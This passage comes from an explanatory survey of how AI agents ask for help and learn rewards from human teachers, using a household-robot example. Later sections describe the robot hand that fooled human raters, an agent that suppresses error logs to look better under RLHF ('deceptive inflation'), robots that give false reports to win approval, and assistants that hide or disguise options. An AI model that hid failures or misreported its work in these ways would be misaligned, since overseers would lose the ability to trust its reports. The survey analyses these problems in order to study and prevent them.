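REVOIR with examples satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied 43 to 44 per cent. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas the other methods could ask while cooking.

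However, without examples, most of REVOIR's advantage came from how it represented its uncertainty rather than from the value calculation. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, another version, which assigns probabilities to complete sets of preferences, satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, while the ordinary reasoning agent satisfied 36 to 37 per cent with about the same number of questions.

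Both tests used simulated users. To check the first test, nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and 6 of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore overlook mistakes that a simulated user would correct, which would make it riskier to act first and wait for a correction.

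### Training agents to ask

If asking takes no time or effort, an answer can't, in theory, make a rational agent worse off on average, because the agent can always do what it would have done without it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best available action. A language model may do neither. The question is useless if the model ignores the user's answer, and may do harm if the model misunderstands it.

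Huang and colleagues therefore define the value of a question by what the agent does with the answer. Their method, CLEAT, starts several simulated continuations from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some, the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it proceeds on its own. If the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the question and 50 per cent without it, the question is worth 0.1. CLEAT trains a separate model, the controller, on these results to predict the value of possible questions. It also trains the agent on them to use the answers.

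The value of a question can rise or fall as the agent improves, because a better agent can make better use of the answer but may also perform better without it. CLEAT therefore keeps updating the controller during training. Freezing the controller after its initial training lowered scores by between 1.3 and 6.7 points in the six settings tested.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings of its evaluation when used with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. On a travel-planning task it scored 63.7 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for the next best method. In two other settings its lead was less than one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

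Huang and colleagues also tested whether information gain could guide training as well as predicted value. When they used information gain to choose which questions to try, the agent did better than with no guidance in four of six settings, but worse in the other two, both customer-service settings, by 3.3 and 2.0 points. Guidance by predicted value did better than both in all six. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. The experiment supports the distinction between information and value, but it also used simulated users, which CLEAT's training requires because it has to replay the same conversation several times with and without a question.

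A robot may have to look around before it knows what to ask. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task called Ask-to-Act, in which a simulated household robot is told to fetch "the cup" from a home that may contain two red cups, a white one and two green ones. During training, a language model with full information about the scene works out which sequences of questions would identify the right cup, and the robot earns rewards for asking them. Its success rate beat those of all the other methods by 40.3 per cent in unfamiliar scenes and 19.1 per cent on unfamiliar combinations of ambiguities. When the researchers rewarded only progress on the task, the robot did little better than chance.

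This robot learns in training to ask as few questions as it needs to identify the object. Unlike REVOIR, it doesn't calculate the value of an answer, so it would probably ask no more carefully about an heirloom than about a plastic cup. The researchers limited it to questions about an object's attributes, location or size, and a language model answered each with yes or no.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

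To decide about the drawing, the robot needed to know a probability and how bad a mistake would be. In an unfamiliar situation it may know neither, and if the mistake is irreparable, it can't learn them by trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what a learner can still guarantee if it can consult a mentor.

In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what she would do, and the learner does the same. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes this probability. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so a learner that is 99.99 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own,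 and the aim is for regret to approach zero while the learner asks less and less often.

The main assumption is that what is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the learner takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′, Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

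where L is a constant. The difference on the left is what the learner can lose by copying the mentor's action from another situation.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. For any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are problems in which it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the situations into many sections and set the right action in each one independently, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to work out the right action in another. With L = 1, 1,000 sections and 10,000 rounds, a learner that guesses in nearly every section has about a 29 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, its chance is about 4 in a million.

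The learner can succeed if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. This means that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and the situations do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how freely the class can assign actions to situations.

The algorithm sometimes asks the mentor at random. The answers let it give more weight to the policies that agree with the mentor, which limits how often it makes a mistake. It also asks when a situation is too different from any earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering, which limits how bad a mistake can be. Before throwing away the drawing, for example, the robot would look for the most similar item that the parent had told it to throw away. If it found only sweet wrappers, it would ask.

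For T rounds, situations described by n features, and two possible actions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

Here d is the dimension of the class, σ measures how evenly the situations are spread, and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the learner meets. The paper extends the result to more than two actions.

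As T grows, both the regret and the fraction of rounds with a question approach zero, but they can do so extremely slowly. If we consider only the powers of T, a learner with one feature would ask in about 10 per cent of a million rounds, and a learner with ten features in about 72 per cent. The second learner would need about 4 trillion times as many rounds to halve its rate of asking. These figures come from an upper limit, so the algorithm may do better in practice, but the guarantee alone does not ensure that a parent would soon have many fewer questions to answer.

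It also depends on a suitable measure of distance. If the robot's features can't separate a drawing from a used envelope that the parent threw away, the robot won't ask about the drawing. The algorithm does not have to be given L or the meaning of the features, but the assumption must hold for the distances it uses. The learner is also only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

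A household robot should also be useful, which it would not be if it avoided catastrophes by never touching anything. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to a learner that must earn reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. In their example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learner can guarantee a good outcome by experimenting, but a mentor can show it which action to take. Under similar assumptions, the researchers prove that the learner's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero.

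The result compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same situation and then acts independently. Some earlier work judged a learner only in the situations it reached, so a robot that had made the wrong choice would count as successful if nothing it did afterwards made any difference. In the new result, the total loss may keep growing as long as the average loss per step shrinks to zero. An early mistake that ruined everything afterwards would add to the loss at every later step, so the probability of such a mistake must also shrink to zero.

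## When teacher and learner divide the world differently

Asking for help works only if the learner can represent the answer. Suppose the robot asks about a sheet of paper on the floor, and the parent correctly replies, "Keep it, it's a drawing." A robot that registers only material, size and position may conclude that she wants to keep paper of that size, and start saving old flyers.

### What the learner cannot see

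Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much the teacher can lose in this way. The intended reward is linear in the teacher's features, w\*·φ, with weights whose squares add to 1. The learner observes Aφ instead of φ, where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. The matrix may drop some of the teacher's features or blend several into one.

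Suppose the parent cares about two things when the robot tidies up: how many sheets of scrap paper it throws away (φ₁) and how many drawings (φ₂). Her weights are 0.6 for scrap and −0.8 for drawings. The robot registers only the total number of sheets:

Aφ = φ₁ + φ₂

She demonstrates by throwing away five sheets of scrap, which is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3. The robot copies her by throwing away five sheets, of which two are scrap and three are drawings. Its result is worth 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, although measured by the robot's own features, the copy is perfect.

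Replacing a sheet of scrap with a drawing changes φ by (−1, 1), and A turns this change into zero. The teaching risk, ρ, is the most that the intended reward can change when φ moves a distance of 1 in a direction the learner cannot see:

ρ = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

The quantity ρ is also the length of the part of w\* that the learner cannot see. In the example, the invisible direction is (1, −1)/√2, so ρ = (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 ≈ 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

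If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own features, the difference between their true rewards is at most

ρ × |μ(teacher) − μ(learner)|

where μ is the total of each feature over the course of the behaviour, with later steps discounted. The distance between (5, 0) and (2, 3) is 3√2, so the bound is 4.2, exactly what the parent lost. For a learner that matches her only approximately, Haug and colleagues add a term for the copying error.

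The risk depends on both what the teacher wants and what the learner sees. In the table, the robot stays the same and the parent's weights vary.

| What the parent wants | Weights (scrap, drawings) | Teaching risk | Largest difference between two piles of five sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paper gone | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 |
| Scrap gone, drawings don't matter | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 5 |
| Scrap gone, drawings kept | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.99 | 7 |

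Extra demonstrations don't reduce the risk, because the learner sees all of them through the same matrix. Demonstrating the best behaviour can even be a bad choice. In an example from the paper, a corridor has five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that copies what it can see may do the same at the left end and earn −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25, but a learner copying her earns −0.25 at worst.

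A learner with a missing feature may also mistake a careful teacher for a careless one. Suppose there are five sheets of scrap and five drawings on the floor, and the parent throws away exactly the scrap. The robot sees only that she threw away five sheets out of ten. If its reward is a fixed amount per sheet, she should have thrown away all of them or none, unless the amount is zero. Haug and colleagues prove more generally that, under a technical condition, if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour looks suboptimal under any reward the learner can express. A robot using the noisy-choice model would then attribute the parent's behaviour to a low β.

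The remedy is to add a feature, which adds a row to the matrix. If the robot could also count drawings, its teaching risk would fall to zero. In Haug and colleagues' method, the teacher chooses from a fixed list of features, such as the sensors available for a car, always picking the one that reduces the risk most. In simulated gridworlds, this did consistently better than adding features at random and almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with each possible feature. Learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic.

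This method requires the teacher to know the learner's matrix and her own weights, and a parent is unlikely to know either. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a more practical approach in which users edit the robot's features in ordinary language. The approach combines three kinds of edit that earlier systems offered separately, and the paper reports that users need all three to fix the full range of mismatches. By contrast, a robot that explains which feature it is unsure about, as in the work of Merker and colleagues, can only name features it already has.

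### When the teacher has the simpler picture

The teacher may instead lack a distinction that the learner has, like the pedestrian who did not recognise a bicycle lane. Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. In their main example, a woman going out for coffee prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude she prefers fast food.

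Standard methods infer only the reward, R, and assume that she plans with the true map. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with the map she has in mind, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose an observer watches her make three trips. On the first, the bakery is easy to reach and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach it only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. She picks her favourite with probability 0.9 when she believes both places are accessible, and the observer initially considers the two preferences equally likely.

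If the observer assumes that she knows the shortcut, the trips have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. The observer is then 90 per cent sure that she prefers the restaurant. Another observer might give her an even chance of not knowing the shortcut. If she doesn't know it, she had no choice on the last two trips, so the trips have a probability of 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers the restaurant. Combined, the two cases give an 83 per cent probability that she prefers the bakery.

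This result depends on the first trip. Without it, the second observer would give the bakery a probability of 36 per cent, and the first observer about 1 per cent. Joint inference can prevent a confident mistake, but the observer can find out what she prefers only in a situation where her ignorance makes no difference.

In the paper's simulations, people walked through grids with obstacles, some of which had passable notches. When the walker did not notice the notches and reached the preferred goal in only one of three grids, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while joint inference inferred the right one. In the other scenarios, the two methods did equally well.

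Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable, and which goal the walker preferred. In the difficult scenario, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with at least 98 per cent in each of the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with the standard method, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The experiment is good evidence that people can allow for someone else's simplified picture, but not that they would do so unprompted, because the instructions told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches.

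The paper also gives a bound on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the construal:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest single-step reward, and the last term compares the true and imagined probabilities of where an action leads. If the walker wrongly believes that one notch is impassable, that term is 2, its maximum. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 180 times R_max, although the returns from two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20 times R_max. The formula shows which factors make the problem worse, but it is too loose here to predict the loss.

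Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. The coffee example supports a weaker claim, because the observer worked out the woman's preference and her map at the same time. Her visit to the bakery on the first trip was part of the evidence that she didn't know about the shortcut.

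### Rewards written for a different robot

A teacher who writes a reward function can make the same kind of mistake about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may leave out states they think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. A parent who believes the robot can't get onto the table has no reason to write a penalty for it, so her reward function contains no sign that she would object.

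Their method looks for that sign in the behaviour she expected. It finds every plan that is optimal for the written reward in the world as she believes it to be. She may want the robot to avoid any state that none of these plans visits, and to reach any state that all of them visit. The table goes on the list of states to avoid even though she never mentioned it.

These lists also include states she doesn't care about. If no plan satisfies both lists, the robot therefore asks her about individual states. Inferring her expectations from the plans is better than reading them directly from the rewards, because people also use rewards to steer a robot along a route, so a high reward may not mark a goal.

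The method assumes that the robot already knows what the teacher believes. In the experiments, the program checked each question against the correct answer instead of asking a person. The framework also requires each of the robot's states to correspond to one of the teacher's. Her states can therefore be coarser than the robot's but not finer, which excludes a parent who distinguishes drawings from scrap when her robot does not.

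### Learning a concept through dialogue

A robot can sometimes learn a missing concept by talking to its user. In *Interactive Relational Reinforcement Learning of Concept Semantics*, Nickles and Rettinger (2015) described an early agent that proposed a meaning for an unknown word and asked questions until it had the right one. They tested it on simulated users. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm that did not know the term "granny smith".

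1. The user tells the robot to put the two granny smith apples in a basket. The robot adds the term to its vocabulary. If it has no evidence about which objects the term covers, it gives each a probability of one half.
2. The robot either starts the task or asks to see an example. It scores each option by a weighted sum of expected information gain and expected reward, and learns the two weights from experience.
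3. If it asks, the user points to one or more apples. The robot updates its beliefs about those apples and about any that the answer rules out.
4. If the robot picks up the wrong apple, the user might say, "No. This is a golden delicious." The robot learns an example of another variety and that this apple is not a granny smith. It then stops, revises its beliefs and plans again, and may ask another question.

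The wording of a question affects how much the robot can learn. Suppose there are six apples. The phrase "the two granny smith apples" implies that exactly two qualify, which leaves 15 possible pairs. If the user shows the robot one granny smith, five pairs remain. If the user shows it both, the robot also knows that the other four are not granny smiths.

Rubavicius and colleagues tested the robot on four scenes in all 24 orders. They compared it with one version that ignored such implications and another that learned only from corrections. The identification score measures how well the robot recognised the apples at the start of each task.

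| Robot | Total reward | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 | 50.5% |
| Questions, without implications | −3.45 | 45.1% |
| SECURE | 0.47 | 51.6% |

SECURE earned significantly more reward than the robot that learned only from corrections, but their identification scores were about the same. Before starting, SECURE often asked the user to show it both granny smiths, and the answer identified exactly the apples it needed. The higher reward is therefore good evidence that asking first avoids mistakes, but weaker evidence that the robot learned the concept better. In simulation, where tasks varied more and a program simulated the user, SECURE's identification score was on average 5 per cent better than the version without implications and 10 per cent better than with corrections alone.

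The robot's existing vision must also be able to distinguish the new concept. SECURE represents each object by a list of numbers from an image model and learns a word by averaging the lists for its examples. If a granny smith and another apple had the same numbers, the teacher could not teach the robot to tell them apart by pointing. In the terms of Haug and colleagues, the dialogue adds a word but does not restore any information that A discarded.

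A robot may also need something other than an example from its teacher. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses the robot's failures to determine what the teacher should provide. If the robot asks whether there is a "dumper" among the parts, the teacher shows it one. If it misnames a part, she corrects the name. If it joins two parts that fit physically but do not belong together, she gives it a rule.

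### A correct answer to a different question

SECURE asks about "granny smith" because the term is new. A robot that already has a meaning for "loose paper" has no such reason to ask what its teacher means. Suppose it asks the parent, "Is loose paper on the floor rubbish?" The parent says yes because she is thinking of envelopes and flyers, but the robot's concept also includes drawings.

If the robot assumes that she counts drawings as loose paper, her yes makes it certain that the drawing is rubbish, and it throws the drawing away. If it instead allows a 20 per cent chance that she does not count drawings as loose paper, in which case she would say yes whatever she thinks of drawings, her answer raises the probability that the drawing is rubbish from 50 per cent to 1/1.2, or 83 per cent. With the rewards used earlier, throwing it away is then worth about −0.8. Repeating the question does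 not help, because she will understand it the same way again. Holding up the drawing and asking about it is worth about 0.6, after subtracting 0.2 for asking.

A related problem is referential ambiguity, in which an instruction's description fits more than one object. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied two remedies. The teacher can choose more helpful instructions, and the learner can reason about what the teacher prefers. Suppose a table holds a red ball, a red cube and a blue cube, and the teacher says "the red one". If she had wanted the ball, she could have said "the ball", which fits only one object, so she probably wants the red cube. In a simulated block-stacking task where both teacher and learner were artificial agents, the two remedies reduced how much experience the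 learner needed.

This reasoning works only if teacher and learner agree on what "red" and "ball" mean. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *How to talk so AI will learn* that most models of this kind, including theirs, assume shared word meanings. They found that instructions to take a particular action work best under close supervision, while descriptions of what is good or bad work better when the learner will act alone for longer. A misunderstood description would therefore cause mistakes in later situations, when the teacher may not be there to correct them.

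*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews research on why misunderstandings persist. In ordinary conversation, someone starts to clear up a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. People do this less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent, so a robot should not take the lack of a correction as strong evidence that its teacher understood the question.

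Several recent systems try to expose such misunderstandings. *EgoAsk* (2026), a system for teaching household robots about a user's belongings, paraphrases what the user said and proposes a new fact without immediately changing its memory. This may catch a misheard name or a fact the robot has applied too broadly. But if the robot replied, "So loose paper on the floor is rubbish," the parent would agree again.

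Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, propose that the system show its interpretation in more detail. They illustrate their framework with worked examples. In one, a client asks for a poster to be more appealing to a five-year-old, and the system shows that it takes this to mean bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons. The client can then say that she wants less text, or that readability matters more than novelty. If she saw only the finished poster and asked for something "less childish", the system might change the colours and leave the text as it was. They do not assume that the displayed interpretation matches what happens inside the model, so a person could approve the description while the system acted on something else.

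Checking behaviour avoids that problem. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) compares phrases by how a language model acts on them, then looks for pairs that the model treats as more or less similar than people expect. For example, a request for a "light-hearted" text may produce an insulting one, and a request for a "thorough" text may fail to produce a detailed one. Developers can look for such mismatches without waiting for users to notice them. However, the method compares the model with what people in general expect, so it could miss a word that one family uses in its own way.

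A household robot could run a similar check by showing the parent everything it intends to throw away. She could spot a drawing in the pile without knowing anything about the robot's features. But if the pile contained only envelopes and flyers that day, she would approve it, and she and the robot would still differ on what counts as "loose paper".

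## When the teacher cannot tell what happened

The parent could check the pile because the robot showed it to her before acting. If she sees only the result, she may not be able to tell what happened, and she can judge only what she believes happened.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an early case in which the people judging the clips were fooled. A simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

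The paper does not mention the hand, but the researchers took some account of what people could see. They told raters to judge only events they saw and to choose "can't tell" if a clip was hard to evaluate, and the learner discarded those comparisons. This helps only when raters notice their own uncertainty, but the people who watched the hand thought they could see a grasp. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because an observer cannot see torque, so their results on those tasks provide little evidence about rewards that depend on something hidden.

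### A bare floor and a closed bin

Suppose that when the parent comes home to the bare floor and the closed bin, the drawing is either in a drawer, which is worth +1 to her, or in the bin. As before, the bin is worth −10 and leaving the drawing on the floor 0. She is 95 per cent sure that it is in the drawer, so her average rating of the bare floor is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

If she compares outcomes instead of rating them, she prefers the bare floor to a floor with the drawing on it 61 per cent of the time at β = 1. The learner can infer the same difference of 0.45 from that frequency. If the learner assumes that she saw everything, it infers that whatever it did has a value of 0.45.

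| What the robot did | True value | Value the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the drawing in the drawer | +1 | 0.45 |
| Put the drawing in the bin | −10 | 0.45 |
| Left the drawing on the floor | 0 | 0 |

More ratings only make the robot more certain of its 0.45 estimate. It has no reason to prefer the drawer, so if the bin is slightly closer, it will use the bin. A more suspicious parent doesn't solve the problem. If she were only 80 per cent sure, her average rating would be −1.2, and the robot would leave the drawing on the floor even though putting it in the drawer would be better.

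Her ratings would be right on average if she knew how the robot behaved. If she knew it always used the bin, she would rate the bare floor at −10 without looking inside. But training changes the robot's behaviour, and she may remain 95 per cent sure long after it has switched to the bin.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their model, the teacher sees an observation o and forms a belief about the events that could have produced it. She then averages the total reward, G, over those events. The probability that she prefers o to another observation o′ is

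P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and E is the average under her belief. A learner that assumes she saw everything recovers these averages and mistakes them for G. It then trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver for a reward of 1 and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure subtracts 6 instead but does not appear in the log, which is all the teacher sees. If only the driver appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

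The table gives average values for two test cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the teacher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10 per cent of the time, and she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90 per cent.

| After installing the driver | First case: true value | First case: as it looks to her | Second case: true value | Second case: as it looks to her |
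|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to the teacher while she overestimates it more. The definition does not require the agent to intend anything. Logging errors would look better to the teacher only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that there was a failure behind a silent log.

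In the second case, the best choice is to stop, but stopping looks like hiding a failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the log will then show that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues consider settings where a given event always produces the same observation. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

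### What the learner can recover from her beliefs

Suppose the learner knows that the parent is 95 per cent sure about the drawer. If a is the value of the drawer and b the value of the bin, her average rating tells it that

0.95a + 0.05b = 0.45

The true values, a = 1 and b = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0 and b = 9. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 19 never changes her rating. A learner that settled on the second pair would put every drawing in the bin.

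Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of ambiguity left when the learner has a correct model of the teacher's beliefs and unlimited comparisons. Two reward functions fit the same comparisons if and only if the difference between their total rewards, apart from an added constant, averages to zero under every belief the teacher forms.

The total must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, and this can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the parent once watched her child put a drawing in the drawer and rated that at +1. If she values the drawer the same no matter who uses it, then a = 1, and the equation gives b = −10.

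The learner can also combine ratings that she gave with different beliefs. Suppose that on another day she hears the bin lid close and is only 50 per cent sure about the drawer. Her average rating is now −4.5, which gives a second equation:

0.5a + 0.5b = −4.5

The only solution to both equations is a = 1 and b = −10, so the learner has recovered both values even though the teacher never knew what had happened on either day.

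Lang and Forré (2025) generalise this result in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe a belief as a list of how strongly the teacher thinks each feature is present, since nobody holds probabilities over complete histories of events. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs she forms from different observations.

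The learner will never know her beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. However, the errors in the reward grow when her beliefs are too similar. If she was 50 per cent sure on the second day and the learner assumes 49, it infers −9.8 for the bin. If she was 94 per cent sure and the learner assumes 93, it infers −4.8, less than half the true penalty. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a related error, in which a wrong model of how the world changes leads to wrong beliefs about hidden states. These beliefs distort the features used to explain people's preferences and, in turn, the learned reward.

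In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with one given the teacher's exact beliefs. The ordinary learner never found the best action, while the learner given the beliefs found it in three cases. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the case where it failed, a successful CUDA installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the learner could not infer which kind of success was worth more. The researchers also constructed an example in which some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the limits of the teacher's view. Even with a correct model of the teacher's beliefs, a learner may therefore need to plan cautiously.

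The experiments show that knowing the teacher's beliefs can help, but not how to find out what she believes. Lang and Forré point out that researchers do not have a list of the features that people use. They suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained model instead. This would work if a linear translation could turn those representations into the teacher's features in a way that fits her beliefs. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it.

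### Finding out what happened before asking for a judgement

The robot can avoid much of this modelling by showing the parent what happened before asking her to rate it. It might open the bin so she can look inside, much as the white lines let raters see where the robot hand was. Her ratings will be about the right events only if any two events she values differently look different in at least one of the views, and she recognises what she sees.

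She may not have to look every time. If she finds the drawing in the bin once and rates that at −10, a learner given her earlier belief can calculate from the rating of 0.45 that the drawer is worth +1. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full observation, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial observation.

Another view of what happened does not help a teacher who lacks the expertise to interpret it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof. The teacher may see every line and still not know whether the proof is correct.

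The robot could also ask the parent what she thinks happened. Lang and Forré argue that if a rater praises the robot hand because she believes it has grasped the ball, the learner should credit the praise to grasping. The parent's answer has to include any doubt she had when she gave the rating. If she says only "in the drawer", the robot will value the drawer at 0.45 instead of 1. If she says she is 95 per cent sure, the robot has the equation from before, but it still needs another rating to find both values. The robot must also know what really happened, because if it can't distinguish a grasp from a near miss, it may learn that people like grasping and still fail to grasp anything.

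If her answer shows that she is mistaken, the robot can tell her where the drawing is before it asks for a rating. A report takes her less effort than searching the bin. The report makes her rating accurate if it is true and covers everything that matters to her, and if she understands and believes it. "I cleared the floor" would be true but leave her as uncertain as before. A robot that has no concept of a drawing might honestly report that it threw away some paper.

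Reports make the learned reward depend on the robot's honesty. If the robot put the drawing in the bin but says it is in the drawer, and she believes it, her rating rises from 0.45 to 1. A learner that treats her ratings as the true reward then gives the bin the full value of the drawer, a larger error than if the robot had said nothing. Suppose she opens the bin on one day in ten, chosen at random. The bin with a false report then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 on average, while the drawer with a true report earns +1. These checks work only if she can recognise the drawing and the robot cannot predict when she will look.

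Lang and colleagues suggest letting the teacher question the agent about whatever matters to the reward. They note that this requires finding out what a machine-learning model believes and translating it into human concepts, a problem that is still unsolved.

### When the assistant controls the view

An assistant that already shares the teacher's goals has different incentives. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world.

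In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the agent that hid its own to get better ratings. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant knows only what the human observes, there is always an optimal solution in which it never withholds information unnecessarily.

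An assistant that knows more than its user may have a reason to hide things from her. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. This would mislead someone who wanted to know every available version, but a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. In a simulated game about choosing products, hiding some of them also destroyed information that only the human had. The more the assistant alone knew, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

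An assistant may also disguise an option to learn what the user wants. Suppose she strongly prefers computers built around either graphics processors or ordinary ones, and the assistant doesn't know which. Both available computers have ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one look like the graphics kind. The assistant learns her preference from her choice and can use it to choose for her later, even though she was misled about one of the computers.

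Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant can exchange unlimited messages without spending time or effort, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant neither hides nor disguises anything. They caution that real communication takes both, and that people and assistants sometimes fail to understand each other.

A fuller report is also not always better for someone who makes mistakes. In another example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She learns the exact values from a full manual, but only which setting is better from a summary. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She does slightly worse with the manual because she often picks the worse setting when she learns that the difference is only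 1.

These results concern an assistant whose goal is already the human's true reward. They show that good solutions exist, but not that training will find them. A robot that learns only to earn the parent's approval has a different goal, so the parent can't rely on these results when the robot reports that the drawing is in the drawer.

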